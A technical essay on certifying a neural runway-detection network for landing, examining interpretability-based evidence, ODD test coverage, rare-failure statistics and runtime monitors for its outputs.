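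None of the eight responded to only one thing. One responded mainly to the fairings under the wings, but also to various parts of the fuselage. Another responded mostly to rear landing gear and sometimes to engines. All 50 of its patches came from Boeing 737s, so it might represent landing gear or something else nearby on the 737. Sharma treats his labels as approximate descriptions. Similarly, a label such as "threshold markings" could hide a dependence on whatever usually surrounds the markings.

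A better check would be to draw atoms at random, show people patches from the whole range of strengths, and have them label the atoms without knowing the rule's labels. The rate at which they disagreed with the rule would give an error rate for its labels. Some atoms may fit neither label. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the University of California, San Diego, score each feature of a sparse autoencoder on how interpretable it is and how well it can steer the model, and discard those that score badly. The runway rule can't discard atoms, because it splits the whole dictionary at the median. Valentin and colleagues themselves call for a formal specification of which atoms should count as content for a given task.

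### Whether the output depends mainly on content atoms

An atom's reliance score is its alignment with the head's weights multiplied by its average activity. Content atoms account for about four fifths of the total score. The objections that follow apply the Stanford paper's formulas to invented numbers and do not come from the paper itself.

The baseline for the content share should be the score of a head with random weights, not 50%. On average, such a head would align equally well with content and style atoms, so its content share would equal the content atoms' share of the activity. If the content atoms were four times as active as the style atoms, the random head would score 4/(4 + 1), or 80%.

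The labelling rule tends to produce this kind of imbalance. If every content atom were active on 2.5% of patches in all four sources, and every style atom on 2.5% of patches in only one, then with sources of equal size a style atom would be active on 0.625% of all patches, a quarter of the rate for a content atom. Real style atoms are probably less concentrated, and they may differ from content atoms in strength, so the true baseline could be well below 80%. Valentin and colleagues report neither the activity of the two groups nor the score of a random head, though both could be calculated quickly from the existing coefficients. The reported 82% would be good evidence that training had turned the head towards content if random heads scored about 50%, but almost no evidence if they scored about 80%.

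The reliance score also counts activity that cannot affect the predicted corner. The head converts its patch scores into shares with a softmax, which depends only on the differences between them. Scores of 2 and 1 give shares of 0.73 and 0.27, and so do scores of 7 and 6. An atom that adds 5 to every patch score therefore has no effect on the predicted corner, yet it would have a very high reliance score because it is always active. It would also be active at the same rate in every source, so the rule would label it content.

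Rare atoms have the opposite problem. Suppose two patches have equal scores for one corner, and their centres are at 0.2 and 0.8 of the image's width. All other patches score too low to matter, so the predicted position is 0.50. Now a style atom becomes active on the second patch and adds 3 to its score. The second patch's share rises to

e³ / (e³ + 1) ≈ 0.95

and the prediction moves to 0.77. In a 224-pixel image, that is a shift of about 61 pixels.

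If this atom were active on one patch in 100,000, it would affect about one image in 390. Its average contribution to the patch scores for that corner would be only 0.00003, so the content share would hardly change. The content share, like other measures of average reliance, can therefore look excellent while the worst case is dangerous. The test images might already contain such failures. Valentin and colleagues attribute the gap between the mean error and the much lower median to images in which the runway is partly hidden or out of frame, but a rare style atom would produce a similar pattern. Checking which atoms are active in the images with the largest errors would help distinguish these causes.

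The two versions of the network have nearly the same content share, although the pretrained one is much more accurate. This is compatible with Valentin and colleagues' view that reliance on content is necessary but not sufficient, since both networks could use the right features, with the pretrained one using them more precisely. It is equally compatible with the score mostly reflecting how active the atoms are.

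A network deliberately trained to use a shortcut could help decide between these explanations. The developers could tint the training images so that the tint predicts the runway's position, train a network on them, and confirm with altered images that it relies on the tint. If its content share fell sharply, the score would have detected this shortcut. If the share stayed near 80%, the score could not be trusted to reveal shortcuts that the developers don't already know about.

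### What removing features adds

Ablation measures an atom's effect on the output instead of inferring it from the weights. To remove atom j, one subtracts its contribution from every patch and runs the head again:

z′_p = z_p − x_jp d_j

Here x_jp is the atom's coefficient on patch p. For example, two patches centred at 105 and 119 pixels, with scores of 2 and 1, give a predicted position of about 109 pixels. If an atom contributes 1 to the first score only, removing it makes the scores equal and moves the prediction to 112. If it contributes 1 to both scores, removing it leaves the prediction unchanged. Ablation therefore accounts for the softmax correctly. It also gives a result for each image, so it can reveal a rare atom with a large effect.

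The calculation takes little compute for this network. Removing each of the 512 atoms in turn from all 47,472 test images means about 24 million runs, but only the small head has to run, because the embeddings before it don't change. The developers could then report the largest shift in pixels from removing any one style atom, which relates much more directly to the half-pixel requirement than a share of a score does. Valentin and colleagues list ablating individual atoms as future work.

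Sharma's aircraft study is an example of such an experiment, and it shows why convincing pictures of features don't prove reliance. For each of his eight features, he took the 50 images whose patches activated it most strongly. He first blurred either the feature's own patch or the three-by-three block of patches around it, and compared this with blurring a random patch or block. Then he left the image unchanged and set the feature to zero inside the network, at one position or everywhere. As controls, he suppressed a random feature and also ran the reconstruction with nothing suppressed, so that he could subtract any damage caused by the autoencoder.

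| Intervention | Fall in the correct type's score | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the feature's patch | 0.478 | 1.5% |
| Blur a random patch | 0.080 | 0.5% |
| Blur the block around the feature's patch | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random block | 1.074 | 4.5% |
| Suppress the feature at one position | 0.007 | 0% |
| Suppress the feature everywhere | 0.098 | 0% |
| Suppress a random feature everywhere | 0.000 | 0% |

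The features identified parts of the image that affected the model's output, but suppressing the features themselves had little effect. Sharma concludes that the evidence for an aircraft type is spread over many features and positions. Blurring a block removes everything in up to a fifth of the image, whereas suppressing one feature leaves the others in place.

His controls could be stricter. A random patch may contain only sky, so blurring another part of the aircraft would be a fairer comparison. A random feature may be inactive in the image, and suppressing it would then do nothing, so a random feature of similar activity would be a better match. He tested eight hand-picked features in one network, so the effect sizes are also unlikely to carry over to runways.

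The result still affects how to design an ablation of the runway network. If several style atoms carry overlapping information about colour, removing them one at a time could make each seem unimportant. The developers should also remove all the style atoms together and compare the shift with that from removing equally active groups of content atoms. However, removing many atoms at once can produce embeddings unlike any the head was trained on, and a shift might then reflect the unusual embedding more than the head's normal reliance on those atoms.

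Even a perfect ablation of these atoms could miss a dependence on style features such as haze, because it starts from embeddings that the earlier layers have already computed. Suppose the coefficient of a runway-edge atom is the strength of the edge minus half the amount of haze. If the head used only this content atom, removing every style atom would not move the predicted corners, but a change in haze still could. To find such a dependence, the developers would have to render the same approach in clear and hazy air and compare both the predicted corners and the coefficients of the content atoms.

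## What incomplete coverage leaves unshown

Comparing an approach in clear and hazy air can reveal a dependence on haze, but only if the developers think of haze and can render it. The same is true of every other condition. The fourth premise of the argument about the Stanford network is that the conditions examined represent those in operation. Developers usually support such a premise with a coverage figure, the share of some total that they have examined. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing what the total consists of, and for the runway network there are at least four possibilities.

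| Coverage of | What one counts | What a gap can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Combinations of distance, light, weather and so on in the tests | A failure that needs an untested combination |
| Visual domains | Image sources that the evidence compares | A nuisance cue that all the sources share |
| Atoms | Features of the network that have an atom in the dictionary | Reliance on a feature that no atom represents |
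| Network behaviour | Internal units or patterns of activity that the tests produce | A response that no test has triggered |

Good coverage of one kind does not make up for poor coverage of another. For example, a test set could include every combination of light and weather but come entirely from one simulator.

### Operating conditions

Suppose developers describe the operational design domain (ODD) by ten factors, such as distance, haze, sun height and wetness of the surface, and divide each into four levels. That gives 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. At ten seconds per image, rendering each once for a single runway would take about four months.

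Combinatorial testing reduces the number of tests by covering every combination of levels within each small group of factors, instead of across all ten. For pairs, each level of each factor has to appear at least once with each level of every other factor. Ten factors form 45 pairs with 4 × 4 = 16 combinations each, or 720 in total. One test covers one combination from each pair, so at least 16 tests are necessary. Sixteen are enough for at most five factors with four levels each, and the best known plans for ten factors have about two dozen.

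Cutting a million tests to two dozen has some justification in ordinary software. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (*Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, 2004) found that failures in several kinds of software came from combinations of relatively few conditions. But people wrote those programs, often with explicit branches for particular conditions. A trained network computes its answer from all the pixels together, so there is less reason to expect its failures to need only two factors. If the runway network failed only when low sun, a wet surface and worn markings occurred together, a plan of 24 tests could easily miss the failure, because any three factors have 64 combinations of levels and 24 tests cover at most 24 of them.

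Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, set a stricter standard, under which every relevant combination needs at least one test. They start from objective DM-08 in EASA's concept paper, which anticipates "coverage of the whole ODD by the test data set" but leaves open how an applicant should demonstrate it. Their method has five steps:

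1. Merge parameters that describe similar conditions, such as the type and intensity of rain.
2. Work out which parameters depend on one another.
3. Remove combinations that cannot occur or do not matter for safety.
4. Divide each remaining range into bins, with finer bins where the parameter is more critical.
5. Calculate the share of the remaining combinations that contain at least one test, and list the empty ones as new tests to run.

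Stefani and colleagues tried the method on VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend. Its five inputs gave 55,296,000 combinations, which they reduced to 192,000 by treating the other aircraft's climb rate and the system's previous advice as fixed. An aircraft that can close the vertical gap at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, or about 53 feet per second, can come into conflict within τ seconds only if the gap is now less than about 100 + 53τ feet. They removed the combinations outside this limit and those in which the aircraft were moving apart, which left 76,416.

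The team already had 1.97 million rows of data from earlier projects. These rows fell into only 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations (3.36%) and 2,001 of the 76,416 (2.62%). The low coverage is unsurprising because nobody had collected the data with coverage in mind. It does show that dataset size is a poor guide to coverage, since the 6,455 occupied combinations held an average of about 300 rows each.

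The reductions can also hide failures. A network might give bad advice only after one particular piece of previous advice, as in the ACAS Xu counterexample that the Reluplex verifier found. Aircraft that are moving apart stay safe only if the network does not tell one to turn back towards the other, and the reduced grid does not test for that. Stefani and colleagues call coverage necessary but not sufficient, because the model may still behave wrongly in a bin that contains one test.

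The choice of bins matters at least as much. The test half of LARD 2.0 has at most about 15,000 distinct camera poses, 30 for each of roughly 490 runways, because every image source renders the same list of poses. Six quantities describe a pose: distance, two angles for the aircraft's position, and its pitch, roll and yaw. Dividing each quantity into ten bins gives a million combinations, of which the images can cover at most 1.5%. With four bins each, there are only 4,096 combinations, and the same number of poses, scattered evenly, would cover about 97%. An authority would therefore have to agree to the bins first, perhaps by asking for evidence that the network's error hardly changes within a bin.

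### Completeness and representativeness

Making a dataset complete, with examples from every part of the ODD, can conflict with making it representative, with examples in roughly the proportions that occur in service. Bougacha and colleagues drew their camera poses evenly from the permitted ranges, which helps completeness. Real approaches presumably cluster around the runway's centreline and the normal descent path, so the average error on these images is not an estimate of the average error in service. Developers could correct for this by giving more weight to common poses, but they would need data on real approaches to set the weights.

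EASA commissioned MLEAP, a two-year research project, partly to find out how an applicant could assess both properties, and planned to use the results to complete its anticipated means of compliance. Three French organisations, Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis, carried it out. The summary of their final report (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, *MLEAP*) gives the contractors' views and does not bind EASA.

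Galibert and colleagues identified more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness, drawing on over 80 references. They tried the most promising methods on small practice datasets, then on larger ones, and then on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage in pictures of aircraft, and collision avoidance. Ideally a method would measure each factor separately, but none of those tested isolated even a subset of the factors. The researchers describe the information from these methods as "fuzzy" and say it needs rigorous expert analysis. The experiments on speech data gave no helpful results.

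This answer will disappoint anyone who hoped for a single number, but the contractors are more positive about the methods as a group. They recommend using the ODD to specify what data to collect, then using the trained model's behaviour to find where the data are biased or thin. For the runway network, an analysis of atoms could help with the second step. For example, if an atom is active mainly in X-Plane images, that would be a reason to collect pictures that vary whatever the atom responds to.

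### Visual domains

Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that if all four image sources show clear skies, the labelling rule will count an atom for clear sky as content. This is a practical concern because Bougacha and colleagues restricted the whole dataset to optimal weather to keep the sources comparable, since some of them cannot render night or bad weather.

Two theorems help to explain when comparisons across images can separate content from nuisance. Neither is about labelling atoms.

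von Kügelgen and colleagues prove a positive result. They consider pairs of pictures, x = g(c, s) and x̃ = g(c, s̃), which share the content c but may differ in the style s. An encoder e, which turns each picture into a list of numbers, learns from the pairs by minimising

average of ‖e(x) − e(x̃)‖² − H(e(x))

The first term makes the two pictures in a pair look alike to the encoder. H is the entropy, a measure of how varied the encoder's outputs are, and it stops the encoder from giving every picture the same output. The theorem states that the best possible encoder captures the content completely, and captures the style only so far as it follows from the content. It has these conditions:

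- Both pictures in a pair have exactly the same content.
- The function g is smooth and invertible.
- Practically every combination of content and style can occur.
- Every style variable has some chance of changing within a pair, and can move to any nearby value.
- The encoder has as many outputs as there are content variables, and training has unlimited data and reaches the true minimum.

Clear skies violate the fourth condition. If the sky is the same in both pictures of every pair, training treats it as content and does not penalize an encoder for recording it, because ‖e(x) − e(x̃)‖ stays at zero.

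An experiment in the same paper demonstrates the effect using rendered images of seven kinds of object, such as a teapot and a hare, against coloured backgrounds. When the images in a pair differed only in how they were cropped, and the crops were small, the encoder's output predicted the background colour almost perfectly but the kind of object only 14% of the time, which is no better than chance. When the colours also varied within pairs, the output predicted the kind of object every time but barely predicted the background colour.

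The theorem's guarantee does not apply to the runway atoms, because Valentin and colleagues trained their network to predict corners, not to give matching outputs for pairs. LARD 2.0 contains near-pairs, since its sources share camera poses, but the labelling rule does not use the pairing. A rule that compared the atom's activity pose by pose, using the same crop of each picture, would be closer to the theorem's setting.

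Even meeting all the conditions would not show that an atom is relevant to the task, because "content" in the theorem means whatever stays the same within a pair. That includes taxiways, car parks and everything else in the scene that every source depicts. The fourth condition warns that a comparison cannot expose a nuisance that never changes, and that warning does carry over.

The other theorem is about how many image sources are necessary. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, study a training method that looks for features whose relation to the correct answer is the same in every "environment", which here would be an image source. Their model has two classes. Some features relate to the class in the same way in every environment, while d others, called environmental features, relate to it differently in each. All the features follow bell-shaped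 distributions, the number of examples is unlimited, and the method is given the environment each example comes from.

If the image is a linear function of the features, the method finds the ideal predictor, which uses only the invariant features, when the number of environments E is greater than d. When E ≤ d, its solution relies on environmental features, and a predictor that uses only environmental features can have a lower training loss than the ideal one.

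A small invented example shows where the count comes from. Suppose the task is to tell whether a picture contains a runway, and the environmental features are warmth of colour and sharpness of texture. For pictures with a runway, their average values are:

| | Warmth | Sharpness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Source 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Source 3 | 2 | 5 | 7 |

Suppose the averages for pictures without a runway have the same size but the opposite sign, and the spread is equal everywhere. With only the first two sources, the sum of warmth and sharpness appears to be a perfectly stable sign of a runway, although both features are nuisance cues. Adding the third source shows that the sum is not stable, and no other weighting of the two features gives the same useful value in all three sources. In general, finding a false invariant means solving E equations in d unknowns, which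 is usually possible when d is at least E.

The theorem does not establish how many sources the Stanford study needed. Taken literally, it would mean that four sources are enough for at most three environmental features, and colour grading, haze, sun height and texture sharpness already make four. But Stanford did not use this training method, the runway task is not a choice between two classes, and the labelling rule does not search for combinations that happen to agree across the sources. The algorithm that finds the atoms does not take the sources into account, so a false invariant would have to arise by coincidence or from a cue the sources really share.

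The result for non-linear pictures is closer to practice and more discouraging. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that a predictor can score close to the best possible on the method's objective and behave almost exactly like the ideal predictor in the training environments, yet still rely on environmental features as much as an ordinary network would when the environment is sufficiently different. If the relation between those features and the answer is reversed in the new environment, the predictor's accuracy falls almost to zero. The method is safe only if the fourth premise holds, that the training environments roughly cover those in which the predictor will be used.

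Developers can use the existing tools to cover more than four sources in good weather. Bougacha and colleagues point out that X-Plane and Microsoft's Flight Simulator can vary the weather and light. Rendering the same poses at dusk or in haze would in effect add new domains. If an atom labelled as content became much less active in these domains while the runway was still visible, the developers would have reason to change its label. A domain of real photographs would be even more valuable, because the aircraft will use real images.

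### Atoms in the dictionary

Valentin and colleagues fitted the dictionary mainly to the four patches per image that the head weighted most, so only about 190,000 of the 12 million patches (1.6%) influenced which atoms it contains. This leaves two gaps in the dictionary's coverage.

One gap concerns features that matter in only a few images. An average atom is active in about 3,700 of the 237,000 embeddings used for fitting (237,000 × 8/512), whereas a feature such as sun glare on a wet runway threshold might appear in 24. At equal strength, an atom for glare would reduce the total reconstruction error only about 1/150 as much as an average atom, so the fitting objective only weakly favors including it.

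The second blind spot is for features that keep the head's attention away from something. For example, the network might have a "taxiway" feature that lowers the score of patches containing taxiways. Those patches would rarely be among the top four, so the dictionary may have no atom for the feature. Yet the correct answer depends on it, and if it failed on an unfamiliar type of pavement, a predicted corner could jump to the taxiway. An easy remedy would be to add some low-scoring patches that contain taxiways, roads and other runway-like objects to the fitting data.

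The dictionary's reconstruction figure of over 90% also lacks an independent test. It comes from a held-out batch of the same pool of embeddings, so the batch shares its airports, weather and image sources with the data used for fitting. The figure is evidence only that the dictionary can reconstruct embeddings of similar images.

Valentin and colleagues list a "dictionary coverage analysis" among the remaining steps towards certification, without defining it. A useful version might measure at least three things:

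- **Reconstruction by condition.** For each part of the ODD and each image source, how far do the corners move when the head receives the reconstruction instead of the embedding? The worst part matters more than the average.
- **Known features.** The developers list what the network ought to distinguish, such as the threshold stripes, the runway's edges and parallel taxiways, and check that each has an atom or a group of atoms.
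- **Growth.** The developers fit dictionaries to images from more and more airports. If new kinds of atom keep appearing, the collection is still too small.

When ecologists survey m sites and find q species that each occur at only one site, they estimate that the next site will add about q/m new species. The same method can be applied to features at airports if the dictionary is large enough to give uncommon features their own atoms. If 13 features each appear at only one of 130 airports, the next airport should add about 0.1 new features, or one for every ten airports. The estimate assumes that future airports resemble a random sample of the same kind, so it does not account for snow if the collection has none.

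### Network behaviour

Because a single image runs nearly all of a network's code, researchers have looked for a substitute for structural coverage. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons (the units whose values the network computes) that at least one test pushes above a chosen threshold. A neuron that never exceeds the threshold during testing would correspond to a line of code that never ran.

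The analogy between neuron coverage and code coverage is limited. A reviewer can ask which requirement an unexecuted line of code serves and remove the line if it serves none. A neuron that the tests don't activate has no corresponding requirement, and developers generally can't remove it without affecting other neurons. A shortcut may also use the same neurons as legitimate features. The runway network that relies on the simulator's colours could have full neuron coverage, because every test image contains those colours.

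If the numbers in an embedding are counted as neurons, the measure can even change while the network's behaviour stays the same. Suppose three tests produce the embeddings (2, −1), (3, −2) and (1, −1), and the threshold is zero. The first number exceeds it and the second never does, so coverage is 50%. If all embeddings are then rotated by 90 degrees, and the weights applied to them are adjusted to match, the embeddings become (1, 2), (2, 3) and (1, 1), and coverage rises to 100%. This objection does not apply to units whose values pass through a function such as ReLU, because a rotation would then change the result.

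In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) generated sets of tests to increase neuron coverage. The sets with higher coverage detected fewer defects, contained images that looked less natural and were more biased towards particular answers. Strange pictures that no aircraft camera would take can push unusual neurons above a threshold, so a tester who maximises coverage may become less likely to find the failures that matter.

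Researchers have since proposed finer measures. One divides each neuron's range into sections, and another measures how far the network's internal activity on a test image is from its activity on the training images. The second seems more useful for the runway network because it can identify images unlike any in training and so suggest what to test next. Using any such measure as a pass mark for certification would first require evidence that networks with higher coverage fail less often in service.

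### How many trials a rare failure needs

A fifth problem is that a dangerous failure may be too rare to appear in the tests, even if the test conditions perfectly match those in service.

Suppose the network fails on a fraction p of approaches, independently each time. The chance of seeing no failure in n approaches is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

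(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if n trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. To show that a network fails on fewer than one approach in 10,000, developers need about 30,000 approaches without a failure. If one fails, they need about 47,000 in total to support the same claim.

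Counting images overstates the evidence, though they are much easier to collect, because all the images from one approach share the same runway, light, haze and camera. If haze causes a failure, it will probably do so in hundreds of successive images. Hundreds of successes in the same haze are likewise little more evidence than one. An aircraft flying at 70 metres per second covers the LARD 2.0 range, from 6,000 to 280 metres before the threshold, in about 82 seconds. At ten images a second, that is roughly 800 images, so 30,000 images amount to fewer than 40 approaches.

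Statisticians correct for this with an effective number of trials,

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of images per approach and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between failures in the same approach. For 30,000 images with m = 800, a correlation of 0.5 leaves about 75 effective trials. Even a correlation of 0.01 leaves only about 3,300.

The images in LARD 2.0 are separate poses instead of whole approaches, but many share a runway or an image source. The Stanford test set has 47,472 images of about 490 runways from four sources. The number of independent trials depends on the cause of the failure. For a failure caused by a runway's worn markings, there are about 490 trials, and a test with no failures would bound the share of runways that cause such a failure at 3/490, or 0.6%, with 95% confidence. For a failure caused by the look of an image source, there are four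 trials, and the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/4), gives a bound of 53%. Even that bound would be valid only if the four sources were a random sample of the cameras in service, which they are not.

Simulation makes it practical to test 30,000 approaches, but the bound applies only to approaches like the simulated ones. Theory offers little support for broader claims. Generalisation bounds limit how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data, assuming both come from the same distribution. Galibert and colleagues found that these bounds can be precise for moderately sized networks but were inconclusive for deep ones.

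Direct testing is impractical for demonstrating the low rates of catastrophic failure that aviation demands. Demonstrating a bound of 10⁻⁹ per hour takes three billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need more than 340 years to accumulate those hours, and a change to the software would restart the count. Butler and Finelli (1993) made this argument about conventional software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and concluded that statistical methods cannot establish such rates, whether for a single program or for several redundant ones. The same arithmetic applies to neural networks.

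### Whether the rest of the system can carry the target

Engineers reply, with good reason, that the limit of 10⁻⁹ applies to a failure condition of the aircraft, and that the rest of the system can catch most of the network's errors. Cima and colleagues take this approach, combining guarantees about the network's performance with filtering over successive images and monitoring in flight. They also consider how to divide the assurance level between the network and other components.

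Suppose the network gives a misleading position on one approach in 10,000, and a separate check misses one in 100,000 of those errors. If the misses are what matters, the combined rate is

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁹ per approach

Measuring the first factor takes 30,000 approaches without an error, which is feasible. The second factor, the chance that the check fails when the network has failed, is harder to measure. Measuring it directly takes 300,000 network errors, all caught by the check. At one error per 10,000 approaches, collecting that many would take three billion approaches, the same infeasible number as before.

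Developers can measure the check's miss rate separately only if they show that its failures are independent of the network's. Its miss rate in ordinary conditions then also applies when the network is wrong. Butler and Finelli objected to redundant programs because testing cannot establish this independence at very low failure rates, so the argument for independence has to rest on the design. That argument is fairly strong if the check uses radio signals from the ground, which low sun and haze do not affect, but weak if the check is a second camera network trained on the same four image sources, since the same cue may mislead both.

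The reply is strongest for less critical functions. For a failure condition classed as major, the limit is about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, and showing that a system meets it takes 300,000 hours without a failure. A hundred aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year could collect those hours in one year, with the network running but not connected to anything the crew uses. The images would come from the real camera, in whatever weather occurred.

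At one approach per hour, 300,000 hours would include about 300 approaches with a condition that occurs once in 1,000 approaches. A shortcut that always failed in that condition would be obvious. If no failures occurred in those 300 approaches, that would bound the failure rate in that condition at about 1%. A condition that occurs once in a million approaches would probably not appear.

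## What a monitor in flight can add

If a dangerous condition occurs once in a million approaches, an aircraft in service will probably encounter it before any tester does. A runtime monitor runs a check during flight and rejects or flags the network's output if the check fails. Developers can place one at the input, at the output, or on the embeddings in between. EASA's draft objectives already call for monitors on inputs and outputs, so a monitor on the embeddings is useful only if it detects something those would miss.

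### Checking the input

The operational design domain (ODD) of Bougacha and colleagues includes ranges that a computer can compare with readings from other sensors. For example, the aircraft may roll up to 15 degrees either way between 4,500 and 2,500 m from the threshold, and up to 10 degrees when it is closer. A 12-degree bank is therefore within the ODD at 4 km but outside it at 2 km. The ODD also requires optimal weather, which is much harder to reduce to a sensor reading.

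Another kind of input monitor compares the image with the training images. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* tests a simple version on a network that draws a box around the runway. The monitor measures brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. It rejects an image if any of these is more extreme than in nearly all the training images.

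Such a monitor can catch thick fog or a faulty camera without anyone understanding the network. It is less suited to a network that relies on a simulator's colours, because none of the four properties measures hue. A change from bluish to orange light could go undetected if brightness and saturation stayed normal. Developers could add hue to the list, but the monitor would still cover only the properties they had chosen.

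The monitor also rejects images without regard to whether the network can handle them. In the thickest of three synthetic fogs, the network was still right on 71% of images, but the monitor rejected 94% of the images it got right.

### Checking the output

A network can estimate its own uncertainty. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, trained an earlier runway network to predict a standard deviation σ for each corner coordinate along with its position. They assume that errors follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution). Apart from a constant, the loss for one coordinate with error e is then

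e² / (2σ²) + ln σ

If errors are typically 2 pixels, the loss is about 1.2 when the network predicts σ = 2, 2.0 when it predicts σ = 1, and 1.5 when it predicts σ = 4. Training therefore pushes the network towards a realistic σ.

With a small standard backbone, the mean error was 0.80 pixels and the typical σ about 1 pixel. The predictions were slightly overconfident, and Valentin and colleagues suggest raising every σ by about 20% for safety-critical use. They validated on a random fifth of the images instead of splitting them by runway, so these figures may be too optimistic.

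A σ learned from ordinary images can also be badly wrong on unusual ones, where the network may be confident and far off. Valentin and colleagues therefore add a geometric check adapted from RAIM (receiver autonomous integrity monitoring), which satellite navigation receivers use to detect a faulty satellite signal. In outline, it works like this:

1. Compute the camera position and orientation that best fit the four predicted corners, giving less weight to corners with a large σ.
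2. Calculate where the runway's known corners would appear from there.
3. Measure the gap between each calculated and predicted coordinate, and divide it by σ.
4. Add up the squares, and reject the image if the total exceeds a threshold T.

The four corners give eight coordinates, and estimating the camera's position and orientation uses six, which leaves two for the check. If the Gaussian assumption holds, the total follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, and the chance that it exceeds T on a good image is e^(−T/2). A false alarm rate of one in 1,000 therefore requires a T of about 13.8.

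In one failure, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close. No camera position fits a runway of the wrong length, so the gaps were large. When Valentin and colleagues added the same 184 m error to the predictions for all their validation images, the total gaps were clearly separated from those for the unaltered predictions.

The check works less well when the corner errors are correlated, and the paper points out that perfectly correlated errors can escape it altogether. Suppose a 3 km runway begins 3 km away, with a near end 10 pixels wide and a far end 5 pixels wide. A nuisance cue widens these to 11 and 5.5. A camera position about 270 m closer would match the near end exactly and miss each far corner by only 0.13 pixels, so with σ near 1 pixel, the image passes the check. A cue that affects the whole picture, such as haze or colour grading, could plausibly cause this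 kind of error.

Conformal prediction is another output method, and it does not need the Gaussian assumption. Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, applied it to two detectors that draw a box around the runway. The developers choose a permitted miss rate α and run the detector on calibration images in which they know the true box. For each side of the box, they find a margin that would have been large enough in a fraction 1 − α/4 of those images, with a small correction for the number of images. In flight, the system adds the four margins to every predicted box. Each side then cuts off part of the runway at most α/4 of the time, so the enlarged box contains the whole runway with probability at least 1 − α.

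Zouzou and colleagues set α to 0.3, which guarantees 70% coverage, and measured 73.9–77.1%. The margins averaged between 7 and 12 pixels per side, depending on the detector and the type of margin. They raised the two detectors' scores from 0.8 and 1.3 to between 53 and 57, on a scale from 0 to 100 that requires a box to fit well and enclose the runway completely. Such margins would help the Stanford corner network, which relies on an earlier system to supply a crop containing the whole runway.

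A miss rate of 30% is far too high for landing, and a stricter target needs more data. The method can set a finite margin only if there are at least 4/α − 1 calibration images, where α is the target miss rate. That means 13 images for a miss rate of 30%, 3,999 for one miss in 1,000, and 399,999 for one in 100,000.

The guarantee also depends on exchangeability, meaning the new image could swap places with any calibration image without changing the probabilities. A different camera or unfamiliar weather breaks this assumption. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only to the average across images. If one image in ten is hazy, a detector that covers the runway in 75% of clear images and 25% of hazy ones still meets the 70% target.

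### Checking for the features the network needs

A network can give a confident, geometrically consistent answer for an image within the ODD without having found any of the features it needs. Valentin and colleagues (2026) call such an image "out-of-model-scope", and their monitor is designed to detect it and discard the prediction.

The monitor uses the atoms from the sparse decomposition. For each image, it averages the patch embeddings, giving most weight to the patches that the head weighted most when it located the corners. Matching pursuit then rewrites this average with at most eight of the 512 atoms. The monitor records only whether each atom is active (a_j = 1) or not (a_j = 0), and a logistic regression turns the record into a probability that the image is acceptable:

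p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = b + β₁a₁ + β₂a₂ + …

Valentin and colleagues require b to be zero or negative and every β to be zero or positive. With no atoms active, p is therefore at most 0.5, and activating an atom never lowers it. For example, if b = −2 and β is 1.5 for a runway-edge atom and 1.8 for a threshold-stripe atom, p is 0.12 with neither active, 0.38 with only the runway-edge atom active and 0.79 with both. A penalty on the size of the β values sets most of them to zero, so the monitor depends on a short list of atoms that a reviewer can inspect.

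At one penalty strength, the regression kept 34 atoms (±6 over five training seeds), of which 78% (±8) had the content label. Its area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) was 0.96 (±0.01). AUROC is the probability that a randomly drawn acceptable image scores higher than a randomly drawn unacceptable one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The unacceptable images in this test were easy to recognise. Valentin and colleagues made them by cropping the same pictures so that all four runway corners lay outside the frame, and most such crops presumably show fields or sky. The result is good evidence that the monitor would detect the error if the earlier system had cropped the wrong part of the picture. It is much weaker evidence that the monitor would detect a misreading of a runway in full view, caused for instance by haze or a parallel taxiway.

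The monitor's task defines an acceptable image as one that contains the content features the head relies on, but the regression kept whichever atoms best distinguished crops with a runway from crops without one. About 22% of those atoms, or seven or eight, were labeled as style. If the labels are right, a texture peculiar to one simulator can raise the monitor's confidence in a prediction. Because no β can be negative, an atom for glare or taxiways can never lower that confidence directly, although it might take one of the eight places from a content atom.

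Valentin and colleagues describe the notion as new. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches* traces the term to Guérin and colleagues, who used it in 2023 for inputs on which the model is wrong. The two meanings can give different results when a network mistakes a taxiway for the runway. The network may have found plenty of edges and markings, so the image could count as in scope for the Stanford monitor, but it is out of scope by the older definition because the network's answer is wrong.

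### How many alarms are real

An AUROC does not say how often a monitor will interrupt a good approach. That depends on the threshold and on how rare bad images are. If a share π of images is bad, and the monitor detects a share D of those and falsely rejects a share F of the good ones, then the share of alarms that are real is

πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

The table shows this calculation for a hypothetical monitor with an AUROC of 0.96, assuming the scores of good and bad images follow bell curves of equal width.

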